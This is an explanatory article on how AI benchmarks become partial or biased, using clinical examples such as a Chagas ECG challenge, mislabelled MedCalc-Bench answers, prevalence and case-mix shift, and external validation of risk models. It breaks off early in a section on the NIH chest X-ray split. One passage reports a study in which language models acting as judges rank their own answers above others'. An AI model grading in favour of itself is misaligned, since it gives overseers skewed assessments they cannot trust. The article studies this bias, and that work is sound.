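# Partiality and bias in AI benchmarks, with clinical cases where training and test patients differ

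## What a benchmark is and what makes one partial

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks also supply training data. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and the European Union's AI Act gives them a role in judging whether high-risk systems are accurate enough, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). In medicine, many of these systems are clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians make diagnoses, predict outcomes or choose treatments for individual patients. A score for such software is based on particular patients and a particular way of establishing their diagnoses, but readers take it as a guide to how the software will do on other patients. Whether the score is a good guide depends on how the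 makers built the benchmark.

### The parts of a benchmark

The format dates from the late 1980s. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress, so it published training data for a concrete problem and scored every entrant on data that none of them had seen.

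A recent clinical example is the 2025 PhysioNet Challenge, part of a yearly series of open competitions on medical signals. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition. Teams wrote programs that read an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and estimate the chance that the patient has Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart years later. A blood test can confirm or rule out the disease, but tests are scarce where it is common, so the programs had to identify who should be tested first.

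Each case here is an ECG, and its label, Chagas or no Chagas, is the answer that counts as correct. The split is the division into training and test cases. The organisers published three collections for training and kept three others hidden, partly for validation (scoring entries while the competition ran) and partly for the final test. Prevalence, the share of cases with the disease, varied widely across the collections as the organisers received them.

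| Collection | Use | Source of the labels | ECGs | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% (Brazil) | training | patients' own reports | 335,621 | 1.92% |
| SaMi-Trop (Brazil) | training | blood test | 1,631 | 100% |
| PTB-XL (Germany) | training | assumed negative, because Chagas is not endemic in Europe | 21,779 | 0% |
| REDS-II (Brazil) | validation; test | blood test | 1,419; 560 | 54.85%; 50% |
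| SaMi-Trop 3 (Brazil) | test | blood test | 3,854 | 28.50% |
| ELSA-Brasil (Brazil) | test | blood test | 13,739 | 2.04% |

The metric is the rule that turns answers into a score. In this competition, it was the share of all Chagas patients who were among the 5% of people a program ranked as most at risk. The 5% cutoff is a rough upper limit on the share of people who could get a blood test in many parts of Brazil. A program that ranked people at random would score 0.05. The last part of the benchmark is the comparison table, or leaderboard, which ranked 41 teams. The winner, Biomed-Cardio, averaged 0.323 over the three test collections.

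### What a score is taken to show

Write $f(x_i)$ for a model's answer on test case $i$, $y_i$ for the label and $\ell$ for the penalty when the two differ. A benchmark with $n$ test cases yields the average penalty

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

while readers want to know $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the penalty to expect on a new case from the same population. (The Chagas metric depends on the ranking of the whole group, so it is not a plain average like this one, but the reasoning carries over.) Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which the first number is a sound estimate of the second. The model must be independent of the test cases, which rules out training on them. The test cases must be independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that statisticians shorten to "i.i.d.". And there must be enough of them.

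The usual way to meet the second condition is to collect one set of cases and split it at random into training and test cases. Both then come from the same population, and the score estimates how well the model would do on other patients from that population. The score gives no information about patients outside that population. The condition itself requires only that the test cases represent the patients the claim is about, but a random split also ensures that the model trained on the same kind of patient. A difference between the population a model trained on and the one it is tested or used on is called a distribution shift, and there are several types.

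The Chagas organisers deliberately avoided a random split because they wanted to see how programs performed on recordings from unfamiliar sources. They also brought the prevalence in every hidden collection to about 2%. In two collections, they did this by adding many slightly altered copies of uninfected patients' recordings. This increased SaMi-Trop 3 from 3,854 recordings to 53,444, so its test cases are far from independent and provide less information than 53,444 independent recordings would.

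The median score was 0.279 on the REDS-II validation recordings and 1.4% lower on the REDS-II test recordings. It fell to 0.236 on SaMi-Trop 3, which has similar patients but different ECG machines, and to 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil, where the machines also differed and more of the patients had no symptoms. The organisers had made prevalence equal across the datasets, so it cannot explain the fall.

### Partiality, bias and what they are not

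Reyna and colleagues consider ELSA-Brasil the closest match to a national screening campaign. The winner scored 0.125 on that collection, placing roughly 35 of about 280 infected people in its top 5%. This is useful, since chance would have placed 14 there. But a health ministry would greatly overestimate the share of infected people whom screening would catch if it took that share to be the winner's 0.323.

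A benchmark is partial when it represents or favours some patients, groups, methods or systems more than the claim made from its score allows. In the Chagas average, two thirds of the weight comes from collections whose patients less closely resemble a screened population. Bias in a benchmark is the resulting consistent error in one direction, which here overstates what screening would achieve. Both partiality and bias depend on the claim, so the same average may be suitable if the claim is only about which program performs best on a mixture of sources.

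A benchmark's partiality is hidden when its documentation does not state it. The Chagas organisers published the score for each collection and described the patients, so readers can see their benchmark's partiality. If they had published only the average, readers could not have found it.

Random error is different from bias. AIChagas, the third-place team, beat the winner on ELSA-Brasil by 0.129 to 0.125, a difference of about one patient that a fresh sample could easily reverse. NIST, the US standards institute, has developed statistical methods for stating this kind of uncertainty and tried them on 22 language models. More test cases of the same kind reduce random error but not bias, and the narrower margin of error may make a biased score more convincing.

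The model under test can also have a bias of its own, and the two are easy to confuse. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, studied benchmarks built from pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence, with a medical error in one note of each pair. A language model that calls every note erroneous is plainly biased. Yet the common F1 metric, which combines recall (the share of bad notes the model flags) with precision (the share of flagged notes that are bad), gives it a respectable mark. With equal numbers of good and bad notes, recall is 1 and precision is 1/2, so

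$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac12}{1 + \tfrac12} = \frac23,$$

although the model has not told a single bad note from its correct twin. Of the 15 models in the study, 13 got both notes right in fewer pairs than coin-flipping would, and the models with the highest F1 typically came lowest on pairs. The habit of crying error belongs to the model. The partiality lies in a metric that gives high marks for it.

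Rigging requires intent. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit", with different models entered for different benchmarks. In that case the party being tested manipulated the results, but benchmark makers can also tilt a test, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) allows that they may do so inadvertently or strategically. The score is equally misleading whether or not the tilt is deliberate, so partiality, as defined here, does not depend on motive.

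### Where partiality enters

Labels can make a benchmark partial, as the choice of patients did in the Chagas average. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can work out medical risk scores from patient notes, and its makers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to extract the facts behind the "correct" answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were likely to be wrong or impossible to compute from the note. Physicians then reviewed 50 of the most disputed cases without seeing the original or the recomputed label. They agreed with the original label in 20% of cases and with the recomputed one in 74%, though these figures don't apply to the whole benchmark because the cases were chosen for being disputed. The original labels understated the accuracy of leading models by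 16 to 23 percentage points, while a system that repeated GPT-4's mistakes would have scored higher because of them. The recomputed labels also come from a model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they raise the same concern, though a weaker one.

The choice of metric can decide which model ranks first, even when all the candidate metrics are respectable. Diagnostic models are often judged by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the model orders patients. In *TabBioMed* (2026), a collection of 48 biomedical datasets, replacing AUROC with a metric based on precision and recall changed the top model on 19 datasets. Replacing it with the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities lie from what happened, changed the top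 model on 26. The Brier score matters to a clinician who needs to tell a patient "your risk is 10%", and a table of AUROCs may point that clinician to the wrong model.

Free-text answers are now often graded by another language model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all the answers without knowing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The comparison is between rankings of the same answers, so a model gains no advantage from writing better ones. The baseline is still other models' rankings, because the physicians' review was incomplete.

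Prior access to a benchmark gives a competitor an advantage that outsiders cannot detect by inspecting the questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems and could see their solutions, except for those to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. It named OpenAI as a partner around the time that OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose FrontierMath score was part of the publicity, and explained the terms of access later still. Branford and Kraft treat this as an abuse and add that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They do not show that OpenAI broke the promise. Whatever OpenAI did with its access, the benchmark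 had a hidden partiality, because OpenAI could study solutions that its competitors could not, and for a time outsiders had no way to know this.

### Whether a benchmark can be impartial

Much of the argument over neutrality is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where things like intelligence and depression cannot be measured directly. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) applied it to MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing exam questions that people often cite as evidence of medical knowledge. They matched each question to ten hospital records with the same drug or diagnosis as the right answer. GPT-4 was more accurate than Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on the exam questions (0.71 to 0.54) but less accurate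 on the records (0.28 to 0.48). On records whose matching exam question GPT-4 had answered correctly, its accuracy was 0.29, hardly better than its 0.28 on all the records. The matching was crude and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the records, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a high MedQA score was clearly poor evidence for what readers took it to show.

A test can also measure something other than what it is meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do.

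One side in the dispute holds that every benchmark reflects its makers' priorities. In *Making Intelligence* (2023), Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li draw on the history of IQ tests to argue that a value-neutral benchmark is neither possible nor desirable. They reason that nobody can test a system on every task, so makers choose tasks according to what they want such systems to be good at. They also argue that calling a system "intelligent" praises it as well as describing it, even when the term has a technical definition. In their view, values also affect how much evidence a test needs before people rely on it, because that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 critical studies and likewise find that no benchmark is neutral. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes benchmarks as "made, not found" but rejects the conclusion that measurement is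 hopeless.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply validity to the inferences drawn from a benchmark score, not to the benchmark itself. Measurements $M$ and assumptions $A$ together yield a conclusion $I$, and testing that inference means stating $A$ and looking for evidence against it. Their main case is ImageNet, the photograph-labelling benchmark behind much of the progress in computer vision. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. Model rankings therefore mostly carry over to new photographs, but the share of photographs a model labels correctly does not.

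I think these positions conflict less than they appear to.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept that once the makers have settled what to test and why, only evidence should decide the result. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that a score used for decisions reflect the usefulness of those decisions and be fair across subgroups, and nobody can check either without a view of what matters. The argument from values shows that somebody must choose the claim, but the chosen claim may still hold. Remedies remain in dispute. Branford and Kraft trace much of the trouble to who has the money and standing to set the tests, which better validation would not change.

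The two sides agree that benchmark makers should declare partiality, but for different reasons. One side argues that priorities are unavoidable, so users need to see them to pick a benchmark that matches their own. The other argues that validity depends on assumptions, and nobody can test the ones that the makers leave out. Alaa and colleagues therefore want every medical benchmark to come with explicit claims, which hospitals would check against their own records.

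*InclusionMed* (2026), an index of AI models for healthcare, declares how it is partial. Its documentation states that the overall score weights five benchmarks equally, that these cover three of the nine areas on its map of the field, and that the model that leads overall does not lead for healthcare professionals. The index is as partial as many others, but a hospital can see how and allow for it. Such openness is not yet routine. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, open until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

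## How differences between training and test patients change a score

A hospital that wants to allow for a benchmark's partiality needs to know how its own patients differ from the test patients, and what that kind of difference does to a score. A score is an average over patients, so much of the answer is arithmetic. Let $P_{tr}$ be the population that supplied the training patients and $P_{te}$ the one that supplied the test patients. A model $f$ trained on the first has an expected penalty on the second of

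$$R_{te}(f)=\sum_x P_{te}(x)\,r(x), \qquad r(x)=\sum_y P_{te}(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

where $x$ stands for a patient's features (age, symptoms, the pixels of a scan), $y$ for the label and $r(x)$ for the average penalty on patients with features $x$. The training patients affect the score through $f$, because a model tends to do worse on kinds of patient that were rare in its training data. The test patients affect it through the weights $P_{te}(x)$ and through how often patients with given features turn out to be ill.

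A random split only makes the training and test patients match each other. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, therefore argue that test data must match the population the model is meant for and should not be a random subset of the training pool. The same arithmetic applies whether the test patients differ from the training patients or from a clinic's patients.

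### Three ways for populations to differ

The probability that a patient has features $x$ and label $y$ equals both $P(y\mid x)P(x)$ and $P(x\mid y)P(y)$. Populations can differ in any of these factors.

The mix of patient features, $P(x)$, may change while the risk for a patient with given features stays the same. This is called covariate shift (*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026). A hospital with older patients is an example, provided that a 70-year-old there has the same risk as a similar 70-year-old elsewhere. In prevalence shift, or label shift, the prevalence of disease, $P(y)$, changes while the mix of features within the ill group and within the healthy group stays the same. Finally, $P(y\mid x)$ may change, so that the same features carry a different chance of disease. This can happen when the disease is redefined. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic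 Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, give the example of a sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of health-record software, whose performance dropped at least partly because outside evaluators defined sepsis more carefully.

These factors don't vary independently. If prevalence rises but ill patients look the same as before, symptoms become more common, which changes $P(x)$. A given symptom is also more often due to the disease, which changes $P(y\mid x)$. The types therefore differ in what stays fixed. The table shows how each type affects three common measures. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the patients given a 10% risk are ill.

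| What changes | What stays fixed | AUROC | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient features, $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | can rise or fall | can rise or fall | holds if the stated risk was right for every kind of patient |
| Prevalence, $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | unchanged | moves towards sensitivity as prevalence rises, towards specificity as it falls | fails |
| Relation of features to disease, $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | usually changes | usually changes | fails wherever the risk has changed |

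*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives the reasoning behind the first two rows. AUROC depends only on $P(x\mid y)$, so a change in prevalence alone cannot change it. Calibration compares the predicted risk with the true risk at $x$, so it depends on $P(y\mid x)$. If the two risks agree for every $x$ in the training population, they still agree when some values of $x$ become more common, as long as no new values appear.

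The expected change between training and test patients depends on the direction of cause and effect. In diagnosis, a disease causes the symptoms, so moving from a family doctor to a hospital should mainly change the proportion of patients who are ill. In prognosis, present features cause a future event, so the same move should mainly change the features. For images, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the picture beforehand. A skin lesion's biopsy result would be the same, but a dermatologist judging the lesion from the photograph might no longer call it "suspicious". Scores on two benchmarks with the same photographs could therefore change differently when the patients change, if one benchmark takes its labels from biopsies and the other from dermatologists'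 judgments of the photographs.

There is some evidence that real models follow this pattern. Van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 later tests of 342 heart-disease models and found that the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This matches the predicted direction, but only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models. The underlying review also had no usable figures on calibration, so the reanalysis could not test that part of the theory.

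### Prevalence and the meaning of an alarm

Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 3%. The model flags 24 of the 30 ill patients and 97 of the 970 healthy ones, so 24 of its 121 alarms are correct, or about 20%. At a prevalence of 10%, it flags 80 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, and 47% of its alarms are correct. In general, with prevalence $\pi$,

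$$\text{share of alarms that are correct}=\frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)}.$$

AUROC is the same in both groups, because only the numbers of ill and healthy patients have changed. Accuracy hardly moves either, from 89.7% to 89.0%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ill patients and the share of healthy patients classified correctly, is 85% both times. A clinic that has to follow up every alarm would find these two situations very different, and none of the three measures would have warned it. (Accuracy is a poor guide here for another reason too. A program that called everybody healthy would score 97% in the first group and 90% in the second.)

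Accuracy can also change substantially with prevalence if sensitivity and specificity are far enough apart. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30 medical image tasks. They tested the networks on sets with equal numbers in each class, then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. Accuracy differed between the two kinds of set by as much as 0.18, and F1 by as much as 0.46. AUROC and balanced accuracy held steady, but this followed from the experiment's design. The researchers changed prevalence by drawing more images from one class and fewer from another, which doesn't change what the images in each class look like.

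Calibration worsens more predictably. Suppose that half of the training patients were ill and the model gives a new patient a risk of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of people at the new clinic are ill, the starting odds there are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The correct odds for the patient are therefore 4 to 9, a risk of about 31%. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can make this correction without labelling any new patients. Godau and colleagues included a version of it in their recalibration, which reduced the error rate by an average of 25% compared with the unadjusted models. Of 53 papers using the same datasets, they found only one that mentioned recalibration.

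The correction assumes that ill patients look the same in both places and that healthy patients do too, which is often untrue. A hospital may have a higher prevalence because family doctors send it the more suspicious cases, and then its healthy patients also look more ill. Clinicians call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which showed that sensitivity or specificity changed with prevalence. In pooled analysis, specificity fell by between 0.1% and 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. If those are percentage points, the model above would have a specificity of between 86.5% and 89.3% at the higher prevalence, and between 40% and 45% of its alarms would be correct, not 47%. That change is modest, but some individual tests vary far more.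 In an exercise test for coronary artery disease, a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and by only 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure. For a patient with a 10% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would imply a 65% chance if their blood pressure was lower and a 30% chance if it was higher.

So AUROC is mathematically independent of prevalence, but in hospitals that rule is only a rough guide. The rule still helps identify what else has changed. For instance, because the Chagas organisers equalised prevalence, the low scores on ELSA-Brasil mean that recordings from infected people, uninfected people or both differed there in ways that affected the programs' output.

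### Case mix and the order of models

Case mix is the make-up of a patient group by severity, age, other illnesses and difficulty of diagnosis. It can change a model's AUROC even when the model has no faults. Suppose half the patients at one clinic have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 50%, while at a second clinic half have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 40%. A model that gives every patient exactly the right risk has an AUROC of 0.74 at the first clinic and 0.62 at the second, although prevalence is 30% and calibration is perfect at both. The AUROC is lower at the second clinic because the patients' risks are closer together, which makes it harder for any model to distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't.

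Difficulty matters as much as spread. Suppose that a model gives every ill patient a score of 3, gives easy healthy patients a score of 1, and gives hard healthy patients a 3 because they have an old scar that resembles the disease. An ill patient outranks an easy healthy one every time and ties with a hard one, and a tie counts half. If $h$ is the share of healthy patients who are hard cases,

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-h)\times 1+h\times\tfrac12=1-\tfrac{h}{2}.$$

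The result is 0.9 when 20% of the healthy patients are hard cases and 0.7 when 60% are. The model is the same in both cases, and prevalence can be too. Test makers can raise the result by recruiting healthy volunteers as the comparison group instead of people who came to the clinic with a cough. Lasko and colleagues point out that somebody could deliberately raise apparent performance dramatically by adding easily recognised negatives to a test set. They also note that a similar effect can occur without any intent to mislead, when a model does better at an outside hospital than at the hospital where it was trained because the outside hospital has more of an easy subtype.

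This example also shows why the table attaches a condition to calibration. At a prevalence of 10%, a patient with a score of 3 has a 36% chance of being ill in the first population and a 16% chance in the second. A model that reported 36% for a score of 3 would look calibrated in the first population only because its errors, too low for the ill patients and too high for those with scars, cancelled out. They would not cancel out in the second population, where the proportions of these patients are different.

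If every model lost the same amount on hard patients, a benchmark with the wrong case mix would still put models in the right order. But models have different strengths. Say that model A is right on 95% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones, and model B on 85% and 80%. When 80% of the patients are mild, the accuracies are

$$A: 0.8\times 95+0.2\times 60=88, \qquad B: 0.8\times 85+0.2\times 80=84,$$

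and A leads. When 30% are mild, A gets 70.5% and B gets 81.5%. The lead changes hands when two thirds of the patients are mild, because B gives up 10 points on each mild case and gains 20 on each severe one. A benchmark drawn from family practice would therefore recommend A to an intensive care unit. Publishing the accuracy for mild and severe cases separately would solve the problem at almost no cost, since any reader could then put in the proportions for their own hospital.

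That remedy assumes that each model's accuracy within a group stays the same from place to place. This is roughly true if the groups are narrow enough, but patients labelled "severe" at a district hospital may be quite different from those labelled "severe" at a specialist centre.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

A model usually produces a score, and somebody must choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Suppose that the scores of healthy training patients follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of ill patients a bell curve centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%. The test patients come from a hospital with a different scanner, which makes every image a little brighter and adds 1 to every score. The patients' ranking by score doesn't change, so AUROC remains 0.92. But at the old threshold, sensitivity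 is now 98% and specificity only 50%. With 100 ill patients in 1,000, false alarms rise from 143 to 450 and accuracy falls from 84% to 55%. Moving the threshold to 2 would restore the original sensitivity and specificity, but somebody would first have to notice that the scores had shifted.

A difference in prevalence can also cause false alarms, even when the scanners are identical. Suppose half the training patients were ill, and the rule is to raise an alarm when the model's predicted risk exceeds 50%. At a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, the same rule flags many patients whose true risk is far below 50%. To flag only those whose true risk exceeds 50%, the threshold on the model's uncorrected output would have to be 90%. Experiments with clinical benchmarks have measured such failures in real models.

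Researchers disagree about how to classify a change of scanner. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* lists scanners among the causes of covariate shift, which would mean that the relation between image and disease, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Castro and colleagues treat the image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy and put scanner changes in a separate category, acquisition shift. Their scheme fits the example better. A score of 1.5 indicated a lower probability of disease on the new scanner than on the old one, so $P(y\mid x)$ changed. The distinction matters in practice because reweighting the training patients corrects for covariate shift but not for a change in the relation between score and disease.

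*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* gives a recent example, from real patients, of a model whose calibration was poor on a new group although its measured ranking was no worse. The simple model predicts radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs after radiotherapy. Its AUROC was 0.708 on the patients used to develop it and 0.718 on 100 patients from elsewhere. However, its predicted risks were much too high for the new patients, among whom the complication was less common. On average, their true odds were about a third of the predicted odds, so a patient given a risk of 50% really had a risk of about 26%. The AUROC for the new patients is uncertain (95% interval 0.576 to 0.831), so the ranking may have got worse undetected, but the miscalibration is clear.

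This case also does not fit the simple form of van Amsterdam's scheme. The model predicts a future complication, so a change in the mix of patients alone should have changed AUROC but not calibration. A likely explanation, which van Amsterdam allows for, is that something the model leaves out, such as a detail of treatment, also differed between the two groups.

### Telling a change in case mix from a faulty model

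When a model's AUROC drops at a new hospital, the patients there may be more alike than those the model was developed on, or the model may be wrong about them. Only the second is a reason to change the model. To help distinguish these explanations, Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010) proposed "benchmark values" in *External validity of risk models*. These are reference figures for how well a model should perform on the new patients, rather than test sets.

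*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes how to calculate two reference values for AUROC, which clinical statisticians call the c-statistic. For the first, the analyst simulates an outcome for each new patient from the model's predicted risk, so that a patient with a 30% risk becomes ill in about 30% of the simulations. After at least 100 simulations per patient, the analyst calculates AUROC on the simulated outcomes. This model-based value is the AUROC the model would get with these patients if all its predicted risks were correct. For the second value, the analyst refits the model to the new patients' real outcomes and calculates AUROC again. This shows how well the same predictors could do with the best weights for this population.

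Nieboer and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts death within six months of a serious head injury from age, pupil reactions and a movement score. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied its training patients and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one of these, HIT II, AUROC was 0.69, a small drop that was the net result of two larger changes. The patients in HIT II were more varied, which would have raised a correct model's AUROC by 0.06, to the model-based value of 0.77, but errors in this model lowered it by 0.08. Refitting raised AUROC only to 0.73, so better weights would recover about half of that loss. In another study, SLIN, AUROC was 0.68 and the model-based value was 0.69, so most of the drop from 0.71 came from a narrower range of patients.

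Simulations, where the truth is known, showed the same thing. In one, the model was right but the new patients were more alike, and AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The model-based value was 0.88 or 0.89, which correctly indicated that the model was not at fault. In another, the predictor had a weaker effect in the new population but the patients were more varied. The two changes cancelled out, so AUROC stayed at 0.92, and only the model-based value of 0.96 indicated a problem. A rival method, a single significance test for whether the two populations match, reported a mismatch in at most 3% of those samples, but in 18% to 39% of the samples where the model was right.

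In the second simulation, refitting the model did not improve its AUROC, because it had a single predictor and no new weight could change the order of the patients. The model's error was in the size of the risks it predicted. A gap between the observed and the model-based value can therefore mean that a model ranks patients badly or only that it overstates how far apart their risks are. The refitted value is needed to tell which.

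In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) first measure how much the new patients differ from the development sample. They fit a membership model, a logistic regression that uses the original model's predictors and the outcome to predict which sample a patient came from. This is a simple partition classifier, a model trained to tell whether a case came from the training set or the test set. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the two groups are nearly indistinguishable, and good performance by the original model on the new patients shows only that the result is reproducible. If the AUROC is well above 0.5, good performance is evidence that the original model can be carried over to different patients.

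The researchers tried this on a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg veins. They developed the model with 1,295 primary care patients and tested it on three other groups.

| Patients | Prevalence | AUROC of membership model | AUROC of clot model | Ratio of true to predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 22% | – | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Group 1, primary care | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
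| Group 2, primary care | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Group 3, hospital care | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.90 |

(The last column converts the published calibration figures from a logarithmic scale.) Groups 2 and 3 were a stronger test of the model than Group 1 because their patients differed more from the development sample. The model ranked patients better in both groups than in the development sample, which the researchers had expected because the predicted risks were more spread out. Group 1 closely resembled the development sample, so they treated its result as a check on reproducibility.

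Yet the predicted risks were far too high in group 1, where the true odds of a clot were about 0.59 times the predicted odds. A membership model can have an AUROC of 0.56 while prevalence differs by six percentage points, because a difference of that size in one variable does little to identify where a patient came from. Similar case mix therefore doesn't guarantee correct probabilities, but it does help locate the fault. If the recorded features are nearly the same and the outcomes are not, then either the relation between them has changed or something unrecorded has. To correct the predictions, the researchers adjusted the model's overall level of risk and left its weights unchanged.

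Van Amsterdam argues that when both AUROC and calibration stay the same in a new setting, the most likely reason is that the setting was not meaningfully different. A change in only one of them is better evidence of a robust model. Group 2 does not fit this rule well, because its calibration was nearly perfect and its AUROC rose by only 0.03, yet the membership model could distinguish its patients from the training patients fairly well.

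### Where these methods fail

Both methods need a test on outside patients, which most models never get. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* estimates that researchers did such a test for only about 14% of clinical prediction models in 2025. The membership model also needs individual records from the development sample, or at least the averages of its variables and the correlations between them, and developers often don't share either. Debray and colleagues warn that the membership model can overfit, picking up differences that are due to chance, and that its results depend on which variables the analyst includes. It can't account for a strong predictor that nobody recorded, and they suspected that it had missed one in group 3.

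The model-based value has a different weakness. It is calculated as if the predicted risks were true, so the model has to produce well-calibrated probabilities. Logistic regressions on a few clinical variables usually come close in the population they were fitted to. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, as Godau and colleagues note, and an overconfident network would have a model-based value too high for any real model to reach. Before using the method on an image classifier, analysts should recalibrate the classifier on patients like those it was trained on. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues later proposed a method that aims at the same separation by standardising results to a stated target population.

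This theory is easiest to apply when only one thing changes at a time. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, studied six sources of medical data covering years of records and concluded that none of the usual assumptions about what stays fixed could be guaranteed in any of them. Features, outcomes and patterns of missing data could all change at once. Benchmarks add another complication because their makers select cases. Castro and colleagues give curated benchmark datasets as an example of selection that depends on both the image and the label, as when a curator keeps clear pictures of ill patients and typical pictures of healthy ones. Such selection can create associations between image and disease that don't exist in any hospital, and correcting for it requires knowing how the curator chose the cases.

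Unlabelled data also cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the model that gives a score of 3 to ill patients and to healthy ones with scars gives that score to 64% of the patients at a new hospital. Prevalence might be 10%, with scars in 60% of the healthy patients, or it might be 55%, with scars in only 20% of them. The distribution of scores is the same in both cases, but AUROC is 0.7 in the first and 0.9 in the second. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes a similar formal point, that under its assumptions data alone cannot distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) nevertheless offers a tool that sorts shifts in medical images into prevalence, covariate and mixed, for the sensible reason that a remedy for one can fail on another. If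 the formal result applies, the tool must rely on a further assumption about how disease appears in images, and users would need to know what it is. Labelling a few patients is a safer way to identify the shift. Among 50 patients with a score of 3 at the new hospital, about 8 would be ill in the first case and about 43 in the second.

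## The NIH chest X-ray benchmark and its official split

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers use it to train and compare programs that detect 14 findings, such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and effusion (fluid around the lung). The official split puts all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set. But the test patients had far more scans each than the training patients, and their scans show more disease.

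### Where the scans and labels came from

The X-rays come from the NIH Clinical Center, which NIH describes as the largest US hospital devoted entirely to clinical research. Its patients volunteer for clinical trials, and many of those in the dataset had advanced lung disease. Even with a random split, a model would therefore be tested only on research patients, who may be quite unlike people visiting a family doctor with a cough.

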